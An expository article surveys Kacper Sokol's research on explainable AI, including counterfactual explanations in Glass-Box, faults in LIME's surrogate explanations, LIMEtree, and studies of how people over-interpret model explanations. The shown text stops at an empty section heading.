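# Kacper Sokol on evaluating and trusting explainable AI

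## Who is Kacper Sokol, and how did his account of explanation change?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of computer science that studies how to tell people how a predictive model behaves or why it made a particular prediction. Lenders, hospitals and police forces use such models, many of which are trade secrets or too complicated for anyone to follow. Kacper Sokol is a computer scientist who has published on this problem since 2018, nearly always with co-authors. Much of this work is about what an explanation must be like for the person receiving it to rely on it safely.

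Sokol took a master's degree in mathematics and computer science and then a doctorate at the University of Bristol. The university dates his thesis to March 2021 and names Peter Flach, who co-wrote most of his early papers, as its supervisor. Sokol then became a research fellow at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, and later joined the Medical Data Science group at ETH Zurich, according to his ADM+S profile page. He is now a postdoctoral researcher in the People-Centered Computing Lab at the Università della Svizzera italiana, with a particular interest in medicine.

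### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. The program that produces the answer is the *explainer*, and the applicant is the *explainee*. In their short 2018 paper, *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, Sokol and Flach give a typical answer, that the application would have succeeded if the applicant had been a skilled employee instead of an unskilled one. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the prediction to change. It reveals very little about how the model works in general, and it is not a claim about what causes people to repay loans.

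The bank could produce that sentence in more than one way. If its model is a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in "accept" or "decline", the applicant's route through the chart can serve as the explanation. Such a model has *ante-hoc interpretability*. A large neural network has no such chart, so someone has to run a separate procedure on the finished model, such as altering the inputs and watching the output. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*. Much of the appeal of post-hoc methods is that they work with almost any model, but many of them only approximate the model, so the explanation can be false.

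### Glass-Box

Sokol's early work relied on counterfactuals and conversation. In *Glass-Box*, Sokol and Flach (2018) described a talking device, built on a Google voice kit, that they showed at a large AI conference. A visitor picked one of ten printed cards, each describing a fictional loan applicant, and scanned its code. A decision tree trained on a public set of German credit records then accepted or declined the application. The visitor could challenge the decision by voice or typed chat, and could correct the applicant's details before or after hearing the decision.

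When a user asked "Why?", the system returned the shortest available counterfactual, and if the user kept asking, it returned longer and longer ones until none remained. Users could ask "Why despite?" to get a counterfactual that left out a feature they named, so an applicant could exclude age, which they could not change. They could ask "Why given?" to get one that included the named feature. With "What if?", the user proposed a change and the system reported the new outcome.

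Behind the dialogue sat a fairly simple search:

1. Collect every distinct test in the tree, such as "older than 25".
2. Describe each leaf, meaning each end point of the flowchart, by the tests on the route to it and their results.
3. Compare the applicant's leaf with every leaf that has the opposite outcome, and measure how far the two sets of conditions conflict. A feature that appears on only one of the two routes adds nothing to the distance.
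4. Offer the closest leaves first.

A neighbouring leaf with a different outcome is one change away, but a leaf on the far side of the tree sometimes is too, because the two routes test few of the same features. The search covers the whole tree, so it finds both. It works from the model's own structure, so the counterfactuals it returns are true of the model.

### What the credit data turned up

A true explanation can still be unwelcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) reported what they had learnt from running the method on the German records and on a second credit data set from the scoring company FICO. One declined applicant would have been accepted with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account at all, or with the account's status unknown. The model therefore treated disclosing modest savings as worse than disclosing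 nothing. This explanation would help an engineer find a bug, but it would also show an applicant what to leave off the form.

According to another explanation, the outcome would have changed if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman. Sokol and Flach use this as a test for disparate treatment, where changing a protected attribute such as sex changes the decision. The test is good, but it would not catch a model that used something closely correlated with sex instead of sex itself.

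Sokol and Flach also found that a single case usually has several counterfactuals of the same length, and they had no rule for choosing among them. If "had you been a man" and "had you saved more" are equally short, a lender who shows only the one about savings hides the discrimination while telling the truth. Showing every counterfactual carries a different risk, because each one reveals part of the model. One applicant had asked for £836 and would have succeeded by asking for £663 or less, or for between £883 and £1,285. Telling the applicant this reveals three of the tree's cut-off points, and with enough such explanations an outsider could copy the model or game it. They left open how many it would take.

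The 2019 paper opens by claiming that the "most fundamental" way to make an AI system safe is to gain users' trust through transparent and interpretable operation. The paper's own examples fit poorly with this claim, because someone who learns about the savings rule has good reason to trust the model less.

### Interactive explanations

Building Glass-Box and showing it to the public gave Sokol a clearer idea of what conversation was for. Many XAI tools let a user drag a slider along a plot or switch between techniques. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argue that this is not enough, because it makes the system interactive but not the explanation. The user can change how the material looks but not what it is about. Asking "Why despite my age?" changes the explanation itself, because it restricts the facts on which the answer may rest.

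Their main reason is that people want different things from an explanation. A doctor explains a disease differently to a medical student than to a patient. An engineer looking for errors and a loan applicant have even less in common. It is hard for a designer to work out beforehand what each user knows and wants, and letting users impose their own constraints avoids much of that work.

The evidence for all this was thin. Sokol and Flach had planned a questionnaire to compare their counterfactuals with the bare decision tree, but in the 2020 paper they report only informal comments from 6 AI experts at the conference and 11 visitors to a research festival in Bristol, all of whom had already shown an interest in the device. Many liked the personalised answers better than the default one. Some found the voice slow and clunky and switched to text. The most common worry was that nobody could argue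 with the machine or convince it that the decision was wrong. The design did not address this, since users could change the explanation but not the decision. Nobody measured whether people who customised an explanation understood the model better.

In the demonstrations, users also tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, where it might not hold, even though the demonstrators had warned them beforehand. Sokol and Flach suggested stating explicitly the range each explanation covers, for example that it also applies to cases identical in every respect except one feature, which may vary between 0.4 and 1.7. Others are still working on this problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes deriving mathematically what a given explanation guarantees, then telling users in ordinary language what they can and cannot conclude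 from it. One of its two worked cases is a counterfactual for a loan decision.

Dialogue also made the leakage problem worse, because users could now request explanations for invented applicants. An explanation such as "Had you been older than 25" reveals an exact test in the tree. Sokol and Flach considered limiting the number of questions, adding random noise to the thresholds, or replacing figures with phrases like "slightly older". Noise protects the model by making the explanation slightly false, and they conceded that it might reduce users' trust.

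### A definition and two trees

By this point Sokol and Flach had a system, a list of desirable properties and no agreed account of what any explanation was supposed to achieve. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, counted more than a dozen terms that researchers used almost interchangeably, often defining one by another. Their own proposal was that explainability consists of insights that lead to *understanding*. Someone gets there by reasoning about transparent information from the model in the light of background knowledge. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the idea as a formula:

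*Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)*

The vertical bar means "given", and context includes the explainee's background knowledge and the setting in which people use the model. The formula lists ingredients and shows how they combine, but it doesn't produce a number.

Understanding is a stricter target than knowledge, because a student can memorise a textbook and pass the exam but fail at the first unfamiliar problem. On this view, the proper test of an explanation is to question the explainee and see whether they can apply the new information to new cases. Sokol and Flach borrow two further terms from Kulesza and colleagues. An explanation is *sound* if it is accurate about the case it explains, and *complete* if it also holds for other cases. A counterfactual about a loan decision, taken from a decision tree, is sound but very incomplete. The visitors who applied Glass-Box's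 answers to other applicants had in effect mistaken soundness for completeness.

Consider how the formula handles a small decision tree, say one with three levels of tests and therefore at most eight leaves.

- **Transparency:** every test is on the page.
- **Context:** the applicant knows how to follow a branch, and knows what "instalment" or "credit history" means in this data.
- **Reasoning:** the applicant traces the route to "decline" and sees which test, answered otherwise, would have led to "accept".

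Even here, the explanation fails without context. Sokol and Vogt cite Bell and colleagues' finding that people tend to assume the feature at the top of a decision tree is the most important, which is not necessarily true.

If the tree grows to twenty levels, it can have up to 1,048,576 leaves. It is still just as transparent, since anyone can read any test in it, but no applicant can reason about the whole tree. Following a single path doesn't help much either. In 2018, Sokol and Flach had already objected to the common belief that decision trees explain themselves, because a long list of conditions doesn't show which ones mattered. An algorithm can do the reasoning instead. It can look for a leaf close to the applicant's with the opposite outcome, perhaps one that shares the same final test, and report the one difference between them. This makes the tree explainable again to this applicant,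 for this decision, provided every other detail stays the same.

That explanation is hard to classify as ante-hoc or post-hoc, because a separate program produced it after training but took it directly from the model's own structure. Sokol and Vogt conclude that the line between the two categories is blurry and that it is more useful to ask where the information comes from. Information drawn directly from the model is truthful even if another program extracts it, but information from a second model built to imitate the first is not guaranteed to be. The paper's subtitle also calls transparency necessary but insufficient. A short linear formula is perfectly transparent, but if its inputs are machine-made numbers with no human meaning, people cannot understand it by reasoning about it.

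One drawback of the definition is that it makes explainability depend on how a particular person interacts with a model, so nobody can certify an explainer as good without saying for whom. Sokol and Vogt expressly decline to offer a recipe. Another drawback is that the formula doesn't separately require an insight to be true, so a reader has to assume that "transparency" excludes one that is clear and plausible but wrong.

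### Communication and the clinic

Two later papers try to specify what "context" means. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023), written with the legal scholar Bernard Keenan, applies the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication to XAI. Luhmann divided communication into information, utterance and understanding, rather than treating it as a transfer from one person to another. In XAI, the information is whatever the explainer selects from the model's workings, and the utterance is the form it takes, such as a chart or a counterfactual sentence. Understanding happens on the receiving side and depends on the institution as much as on the individual. For example, a doctor reads a prediction under a hospital's protocols, while a lawyer looking at the same prediction later would want to know other things about it.

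Keenan and Sokol therefore conclude that no case has a single true explanation, only a range of possible selections and presentations. They regard the explainee as a partner in communication, but insist that the machine can only simulate its side. Drawing on Luhmann lets them consider organisations as well as individual users. However, their practical advice (build for dialogue, let people ask again, find out who the stakeholders are) overlaps heavily with the 2020 paper, and their argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. They also count communication as successful when the receiving system can accept or reject information with enough confidence for the situation, which is risky because people can confidently accept things that are false. They do warn elsewhere in the paper that post-hoc explanations may look plausible and mislead.

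In 2025, Sokol published *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* in *npj Digital Medicine* with Vogt and James Fackler, a critical-care specialist at Johns Hopkins. They ask why so few medical AI systems are used in patient care. They argue that most "decision support" gives the doctor a finished conclusion and an explanation to justify it, rather than helping the doctor decide.

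Their running example is sepsis in children, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors find hard to define, let alone predict. Many models rely on snapshots of the patient taken at fixed intervals. But a child heading for intensive care and a child nearly ready to go home can pass through the same set of readings, and a snapshot model will then give both the same prediction. Doctors give antibiotics early because delay can kill, and by some estimates more than 98% of treated newborns get them unnecessarily or for too long.

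Sokol and colleagues prefer a tool that helps the doctor think ahead. If a test result is missing, the system could show how the patient might fare under each possible result, and how likely each course is, instead of guessing the result. It could also point out evidence that does not fit the current diagnosis, since doctors often err by clinging to a first impression. The doctor would still make the decision and be responsible for it. The article is a perspective piece and reports no trial, so it is not yet known whether doctors would make better decisions with such a tool.

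### How much changed

Sokol's account of explanation changed less than his change of vocabulary suggests. In the 2018 papers, he already wrote about lay users steering explanations to suit themselves and denied that a large decision tree is self-explanatory. The role of conversation is almost unchanged in the later Luhmann paper.

Sokol's claims for counterfactuals became more modest. In 2018, *Glass-Box* presented them as understandable without technical knowledge. After seeing people generalise them too far, Sokol and Flach treated understanding as dependent on what the explainee already knows. Sokol's account also widened from single answers about single predictions to the whole setting in which a person has to act on a prediction. By 2025, it treated explaining a prediction as only one of several ways a system might help. Some of this change surely reflects the people Sokol worked with,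 since a mock loan desk and a paediatric ward raise different concerns.

Sokol's account changed most clearly on trust. The 2019 paper described trust as the most fundamental route to safety, though it tied trust to transparency and never recommended winning it by other means. In 2025 Sokol and colleagues write that AI integration "cannot be premised on *trust*", a concept they consider ill-suited to technology, and they want people to judge systems by reliability and robustness. Trusting explanations was less risky in the earlier work because Glass-Box read its counterfactuals directly off the tree, so they were true of the model. Post-hoc explainers of opaque models give no such assurance, and for that reason Sokol and colleagues call these explainers' output unacceptable in some safety-critical uses.

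## When does an explanation misdescribe the model?

Glass-Box took its explanations directly from the model. When a model is too opaque for that, people usually fit a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to its outputs and interpret the surrogate instead. The best-known surrogate explainer is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the model's, and the bar chart it produces can look neat even when fidelity is poor.

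In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) broke this procedure into parts to find where the mismatches come from. Sokol and Flach (2020) then focused on its first step in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*. A later version appeared in 2024 as *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*.

### LIME, step by step

LIME first restates the case in features that a person can read, called the *interpretable representation*. A sentence becomes a list of words, a photograph becomes a set of patches, and a number such as income becomes a range. Each word, patch or range is either present (1) or absent (0), and all are present in the original case.

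Text is the easiest input to remove parts from, because a program can delete a word. Image models can't process pictures with holes in them, so LIME paints over a patch with the patch's own average colour. Sokol and Flach show a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they painted over every patch but one with its average colour, the probability only fell to 77%, because the edges between patches still showed the dog. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. Average colours can therefore make patches that the network relies on look unimportant. Sokol and Flach repeated the test on 100 photographs with eight ways of colouring and between 5 and 40 patches. Average colours hid the least information every time, and they hid even less when the patches were small. A single fixed colour worked better, but this relies on the model not associating that colour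 with any particular class.

With tabular data, the problem is how LIME divides numerical features into ranges. It usually cuts each feature at the quartiles of the data and reuses those cuts for every case. The quartiles depend on how the data are spread, not on where the model's prediction changes. LIME then merges every range except the one containing the case into a single "absent" value. For an applicant with a middling income, very low and very high incomes therefore count as the same value, even if the model treats them in opposite ways.

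The second step is to sample altered copies. For a sentence or photograph, LIME switches parts off at random. In a table, switching off "income between £20,000 and £30,000" leaves the new income unspecified, so LIME draws a value at random from another range. Sokol and colleagues identify this draw as one reason two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations, an instability that earlier researchers had noticed but could not trace to its source. For tables, they propose sampling real values first and converting them to ranges afterwards, so that nothing has to be converted back. The sampler must then be designed to stay close to the case but still reach far enough to find a different prediction, because a surrogate cannot learn anything if every altered copy gets the same one. On a standard data set of iris flowers, some samplers had trouble finding the nearest boundary between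 predictions when the chosen flower lay far from it.

Next, LIME runs the model on the copies. This step adds no approximation because the outputs come from the model itself, but many of the copies are unlike anything in the training data. LIME records the probability of only one class. If that probability is 40%, the surrogate cannot show whether one other class has the remaining 60% or several classes share it.

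LIME then gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's surrogate can degenerate when this focus is too tight, although a tighter focus might seem safer because most curves look straight from close up. An altered copy differs from the original by at least one whole patch or range, so a very narrow focus gives almost no weight to any copy with a visible change.

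Finally, LIME fits a sparse linear model, which keeps a handful of features and gives each a coefficient. A positive coefficient supposedly means that the feature supports the prediction. The model adds up the features' effects as if they were separate, which is rarely true of neighbouring patches or words. Sokol and colleagues tried a linear surrogate on two interlocking crescents of points, and it put part of one crescent on the wrong side of the line. A small decision tree followed the boundary much more closely.

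Even a well-fitted coefficient may not measure what a reader expects. Sokol and Flach worked out the case of two features, leaving aside distance weights and a constant term. Call the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂. They solve these equations:

*θ₁ + p₁θ₂ = a₁*

*p₂θ₁ + θ₂ = a₂*

Here *a₁* is the model's average prediction among sampled points that share the case's range on the first feature, and *p₁* is the fraction of those points that also share its range on the second. *a₂* and *p₂* are the same quantities with the features swapped. The coefficients therefore depend on averages and on how many points the sampler put in each box. The location of a prediction flip within a range affects them only by changing the average. Sokol and Flach point out that someone could manipulate an explanation by changing the number of points in the right boxes, without breaking the method's rules.

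### An illustration with one feature

This invented example shows how a badly placed range can reverse an explanation. A model predicts 1 when *x* exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, and *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The case to explain is *x* = 4.5, for which the model predicts 0. Suppose the interpretable representation puts this case in a bin from 4 to 8.

Three quarters of that bin lies above 5, so the average prediction inside it is 0.75. Outside the bin, the model predicts 0 from 0 to 4 and 1 from 8 to 10, so the average is 2/6, or 0.33. With a single on/off feature, the linear surrogate reproduces these two averages, and its coefficient is the difference between them.

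| Bin containing 4.5 | Average inside | Average outside | Coefficient | Surrogate's prediction at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.75 | 0.33 | +0.42 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

From the first row, a reader would conclude that having *x* between 4 and 8 supports class 1, but the model puts this case in class 0. More samples would only estimate the wrong coefficient more precisely. Distance weights don't help if LIME measures distance in the on/off feature, because every point in the bin then counts as equally close. Cutting at 5 removes the error. If the old cut at 4 stays, as in the second row, the surrogate is right about this case but still groups together two regions where the model behaves differently. With bins from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, the surrogate matches the model everywhere.

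In practice nobody knows beforehand where an opaque model's prediction changes, so Sokol and Flach suggest fitting a decision tree to the model's predictions to find the cuts. They compared this with quartile cuts on four public data sets, measuring how uniform the outcomes were within each box. On house prices, the tree needed 80 boxes to do better overall than the quartile method did with 441. On diabetes data, it needed 224 boxes to beat the quartile method's 428. Because they used recorded outcomes in place of a model's predictions, the experiment supports the method of cutting but doesn't test a finished explainer.

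### Building an explainer from parts

The bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself") framework treats LIME as one choice among many and splits any surrogate explainer into three modules: the interpretable representation, the sampler and the method that generates the explanation. For tabular data, a user might sample near the case being explained in the original features and fit a small decision tree, which learns where to split the features. For a photograph, a user could draw the patches around whole objects. The open-source toolbox *FAT Forensics* (2019) supplies the components.

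The choices constrain one another, so a user has to understand all three modules. LIME presumably appeals to people largely because it spares them this work. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists more than thirty variants of LIME, including bLIMEy. Sokol and colleagues planned to measure how well a surrogate follows the nearest boundary, how well it imitates the model close to the case, and how far it holds elsewhere. They described these as competing objectives, so a single fidelity score can hide a trade-off.

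### LIMEtree

Sokol and Flach later built an explainer along these lines in *LIMETREE* (2025). LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and the resulting explanations can be hard to reconcile. Their explainer instead fits one regression tree that estimates the probabilities of several classes at once.

One example is a photograph of a dog with a ball, which a network labels "tennis ball" with 99.28% probability, ahead of "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever". LIME produces three charts, but it is difficult to tell from them how the network distinguishes the two breeds. LIMEtree lets a user ask about combinations of patches. Hiding the ball gives "golden retriever" at 97%, but hiding one more patch as well gives "tennis ball" again, even though the ball is still hidden.

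Sokol and Flach compared the two methods on 1,659 ImageNet photographs, nearly 10,000 small images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 36 wines and 2,500 plots of forest. For each altered copy, they took the model's and the surrogate's probabilities for each of the top three classes, squared the differences and halved their sum. They then averaged this loss over the copies, giving more weight to those closer to the original. The table shows the mean loss multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

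| Data and model | LIME | Tree at 66% of full depth | Post-processed tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 56 | 6.91 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 3.2 | 0.9 | 58.0 | 0.8 |
| Forest Covertypes, neural network | 6.2 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.7 |

The ordinary tree's loss was between about a ninth and a third of LIME's, even though LIME used all of its features, which is its most accurate setting. The comparison was less fair to LIME on simplicity, because Sokol and Flach measured a tree's complexity by its depth. With nine patches, LIME uses nine coefficients, while a tree at two thirds of full depth has six levels and up to 64 leaves.

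The zeros in the last column follow from how the tree is built. A photograph with eight patches has 2⁸, or 256, combinations of visible and hidden patches, and a complete tree has a leaf for each, so it works as a lookup table of the model's outputs. With tabular data, zeros are not guaranteed, because "absent" covers many actual values and one leaf has to represent them all.

The post-processed tree is a compromise. Sokol and Flach take the least altered copy that belongs in each leaf, run the model on it and write the model's output into the leaf. On photographs, this makes the tree's counterfactuals exact without requiring a complete tree. On tables, it makes the results much worse, as the 58.0 for wine shows, because one randomly reconstructed copy represents the rest of its leaf poorly.

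Participants in a pilot study rated the tree difficult to use despite its better fidelity, and they rated LIME easy. They nevertheless answered 25% more questions about the model correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. The study had only eight participants, too few to establish much, and six of them had a background in machine learning. The authors expect software to extract the answers from the tree in future.

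### Where the information comes from

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. Rudin reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

Sokol and Vogt accept much of this. They call post-hoc explanation of black boxes unsuitable for fields such as medicine because nothing guarantees that it is truthful. They consider the models Rudin prefers best suited to such work. But they judge an explanation by where its information comes from, so a post-hoc one can still be truthful. For example, a program can vary one loan applicant's income and plot the model's output at each value. This plot, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve, is post-hoc, but every point on it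 is the model's own output.

Sokol and Vogt call information *endogenous* when it comes directly from a transparent model and uses the same features as the model, as Glass-Box's counterfactuals did. *Exogenous* information comes from a second model or relies on a different representation of the data. LIME's charts are usually exogenous for both reasons. Explainers also differ in whether they read the model's structure or only change its inputs and observe the outputs.

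LIMEtree shows that exogenous information can be exact under the right conditions. It also weakens Rudin's argument, because a table of 256 answers about one photograph can be completely faithful to the network and far smaller than it. However, the tree matches the network's outputs only on copies of that photograph with black patches, and a different patch colour could produce a different tree. Matching the outputs also doesn't show how the network computed them.

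### Two defences of post-hoc explanation

Two recent papers argue that critics such as Rudin ask too much of post-hoc methods. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) focuses on science, where researchers often care less about the model than about what it models. Under Oh's standard of *bounded factivity*, an explanation may simplify as long as its users state the limits and test what it suggests.

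Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. Post-hoc methods showed their best model focusing on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, although researchers usually associate type 2 diabetes with beta cells. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and nearby fat cells, which was shorter in patients with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The explanation only had to suggest something worth measuring, because the team could then test it on the tissue directly.

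This is a good defence of post-hoc methods as a source of hypotheses. It doesn't challenge Sokol's claim about truth, since Oh accepts that the explanations are approximate. It does count against any general dismissal of exogenous information, and it fits Sokol's view that the right explanation depends on its use. Oh also cites work by Bilodeau and colleagues in which methods designed for a specific task proved more reliable than general-purpose ones, which is close to the argument for bLIMEy. But Oh relies on one case study and admits having no measure of when an explanation is bounded enough.

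Oh also replies to Rudin that interpretable models simplify the world, so a simplified account of a model should be no less acceptable. This is less convincing for the loan applicant. An interpretable model may be wrong about who repays loans, but its rules are still the actual reason for the refusal, whereas a surrogate can also be wrong about that reason.

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend these methods in medicine, where Sokol and Vogt think them unsuitable. They note that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement. Their strongest evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it provided *saliency masks*, which highlight the areas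 that most influenced its output, than when it didn't. Experts who saw the explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change.

These findings bear on Sokol's claim that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for high-stakes work. If an approximate explanation helps doctors catch more lesions, the lack of a guarantee that it is true is not enough reason to reject it. The X-ray result is weaker evidence that the masks described the model correctly, because a mask could help by drawing attention to the right part of the lung. The evidence that explanations help is also mixed. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse, and they call for more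 research on when explanations help.

Both defences assume that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be useful, but a lender in a dispute with a rejected applicant may not. Bordt and Raidl (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to meet legal duties of transparency in such disputes. Sokol's analysis of LIME gives a reason to agree, because a lender who chooses the ranges and the sample can influence which features appear to matter. Building explainers from parts makes those choices visible to an engineer but not to the applicant, who sees only the resulting explanation.

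## Why do people misread explanations and trust them too much?

A loan applicant who receives an explanation can make three mistakes. The first is to believe a false explanation, such as a surrogate model's chart that gives income as the reason for the rejection when the original model hardly used it. The second is to draw a false conclusion from a true explanation. An applicant who is correctly told that more than £100 in savings would have changed the decision may infer that savings affect the model's decisions more than anything else, or that a friend with £150 will get the loan. The third is to ignore the content and trust the model because it came with an explanation.

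A more faithful explainer produces fewer false explanations, but it doesn't help people who read too much into a true one or who would accept anything presented as an explanation. Sokol warns about all three problems in his papers, though the experiments he co-authored deal mainly with false conclusions.

### Empty reasons at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the classic evidence that people accept empty reasons. In the best known of its three field experiments, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. "Because I have to make copies" worked on 93%, although everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. If people treat a computer's explanations the same way, they could trust a meaningless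 explanation as much as a good one.

Those figures are for a small favour, copying five pages. When the experimenter had twenty pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving none (24% agreed in both cases), while the real reason raised agreement to 42%. People seem to listen more carefully when agreeing has consequences for them, and a refused loan has more serious consequences than a wait at the copier.

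Later work with the same set-up also found that people paid attention to the reason they were given. In the first of four studies in Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was something the asker could control. The original study is still far better known. A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, reported that the original had 1,514 citations, including uncritical mentions in recent applied journals. The original experiment shows that an empty reason can get people to agree when little is at stake, but this only weakly supports a general claim about AI explanations.

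### Feeling that one understands

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one works. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Sokol and Flach use Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between *functional* and *structural* understanding. Functional understanding of a lamp means knowing that the switch turns it on, and structural understanding means knowing how the circuit works. Someone under the illusion can work the switch but wrongly believes they understand the circuit.

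Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in non-technical users of XAI. The explanations showed how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Forty people took part in a moderated study and 107 crowd workers in an unmoderated one. Users formed a general picture of the model from explanations of individual cases, much as visitors to Glass-Box had, and they rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

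People can make such mistakes even with a model they can read in full. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes in two public-policy settings. They measured, among other things, whether people could anticipate a model's output and name its most important feature. The interpretable models were no easier to explain. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information can confuse people.

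The feature at the top of a decision tree need not be the most important, though study participants tended to assume it was. In an invented example, a tree first splits applicants by whether they have held a job for more than a year. Those who have need more than £100 in savings to be accepted, and the rest need more than £120. Employment is at the top, but it affects the decision only for people whose savings fall between those two amounts.

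### True explanations and false conclusions

In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) planned a study to detect this kind of error. They chose linear, polynomial and logistic models and shallow decision trees, and took the explanations directly from the models. Examples include a model's formula, a picture of the boundary between outcomes and a counterfactual sentence. An unfaithful explainer therefore could not be the cause of a participant's false belief.

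They proposed three measures. *Comprehension* includes understanding what an explanation contains and noticing what it leaves out. *Confidence* is how sure people are of their understanding, and *contentment* is how informative and reliable they find the explanation. In one sample task, a participant learns that the bank refused a loan because of the applicant's income, and must judge whether a larger monthly repayment would change the decision. The explanation doesn't mention repayments, so the right answer is "can't say".

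Small and colleagues also considered invented settings, such as treating a sick extraterrestrial, where nobody could use medical knowledge. They leaned towards realistic settings because participants might not care much about an alien patient. The paper is only a plan, with no participants or results.

Xuan, Sokol and others then ran a study along these lines with 200 people online. They posted it in 2023 as *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* and published the journal version in 2025 as *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The study covered four types of explanation: the model's own structure, a picture of its decision boundary, a counterfactual and a feature-importance chart. Participants answered questions about what each explanation stated and what it left unspecified, and rated their confidence.

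Feature-importance charts and pictures of decision boundaries were easy to understand but especially easy to over-interpret. People's confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on information the explanation stated, but they were overconfident when they misread it. Some repeated the mistake about the top of the decision tree.

The study didn't establish that people who understand an explanation better also read more into it, though the journal title could suggest this. Participants who did better on the stated information did not differ significantly from the others on the unstated information (p = 0.10), but with 200 people, a modest link is still possible. The title's warning is based on the comparison between types of explanation, which showed that an easily understood chart can still mislead.

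### Choosing a second explanation

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. A bank could do this instead of listing everything its explanation leaves out, since that list would be long and few applicants would read it.

Their example is a model that predicts heart attacks. A feature chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's risk, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributed more.

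To find such a pair, a designer first works out what the original explanation states, what it omits and which omission people are likely to fill in wrongly. The second explanation should then meet four criteria:

- **Novelty:** it adds information that the first lacks.
- **Granularity:** it may give a broader or a more detailed view, such as the whole model instead of one case.
- **Non-redundancy:** it repeats little of the first.
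- **Coherency:** it shares enough context for people to connect the two.

Xuan and colleagues also give a formula for how much a second explanation *Y* adds to a first explanation *X*:

*IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)*

*H(Y)* is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, *I(X; Y)* is the amount that the two explanations share, and *IG* is the information gain. In an invented example, three explanations that could be paired with a counterfactual each contain 6 units of information. A set of decision rules shares 5 units with the counterfactual, for a gain of 1. A feature chart for the same patient shares 2, for a gain of 4. A ranking of features across all patients shares none, for a gain of 6.

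The ranking has the highest gain, but Xuan and colleagues reject that pairing because people would struggle to connect an overall ranking with one patient's case. They want the overlap to be low but above zero, and don't specify how low. They also don't fix a unit for *H*, though they suggest proxies such as the explanation's length or number of features. The formula counts any new information as a gain, whether or not it corrects a misreading, so the main task is to predict the misreading beforehand. Xuan and colleagues did not calculate these quantities for any actual pair, and they left tests with people for later.

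### Testing it with people

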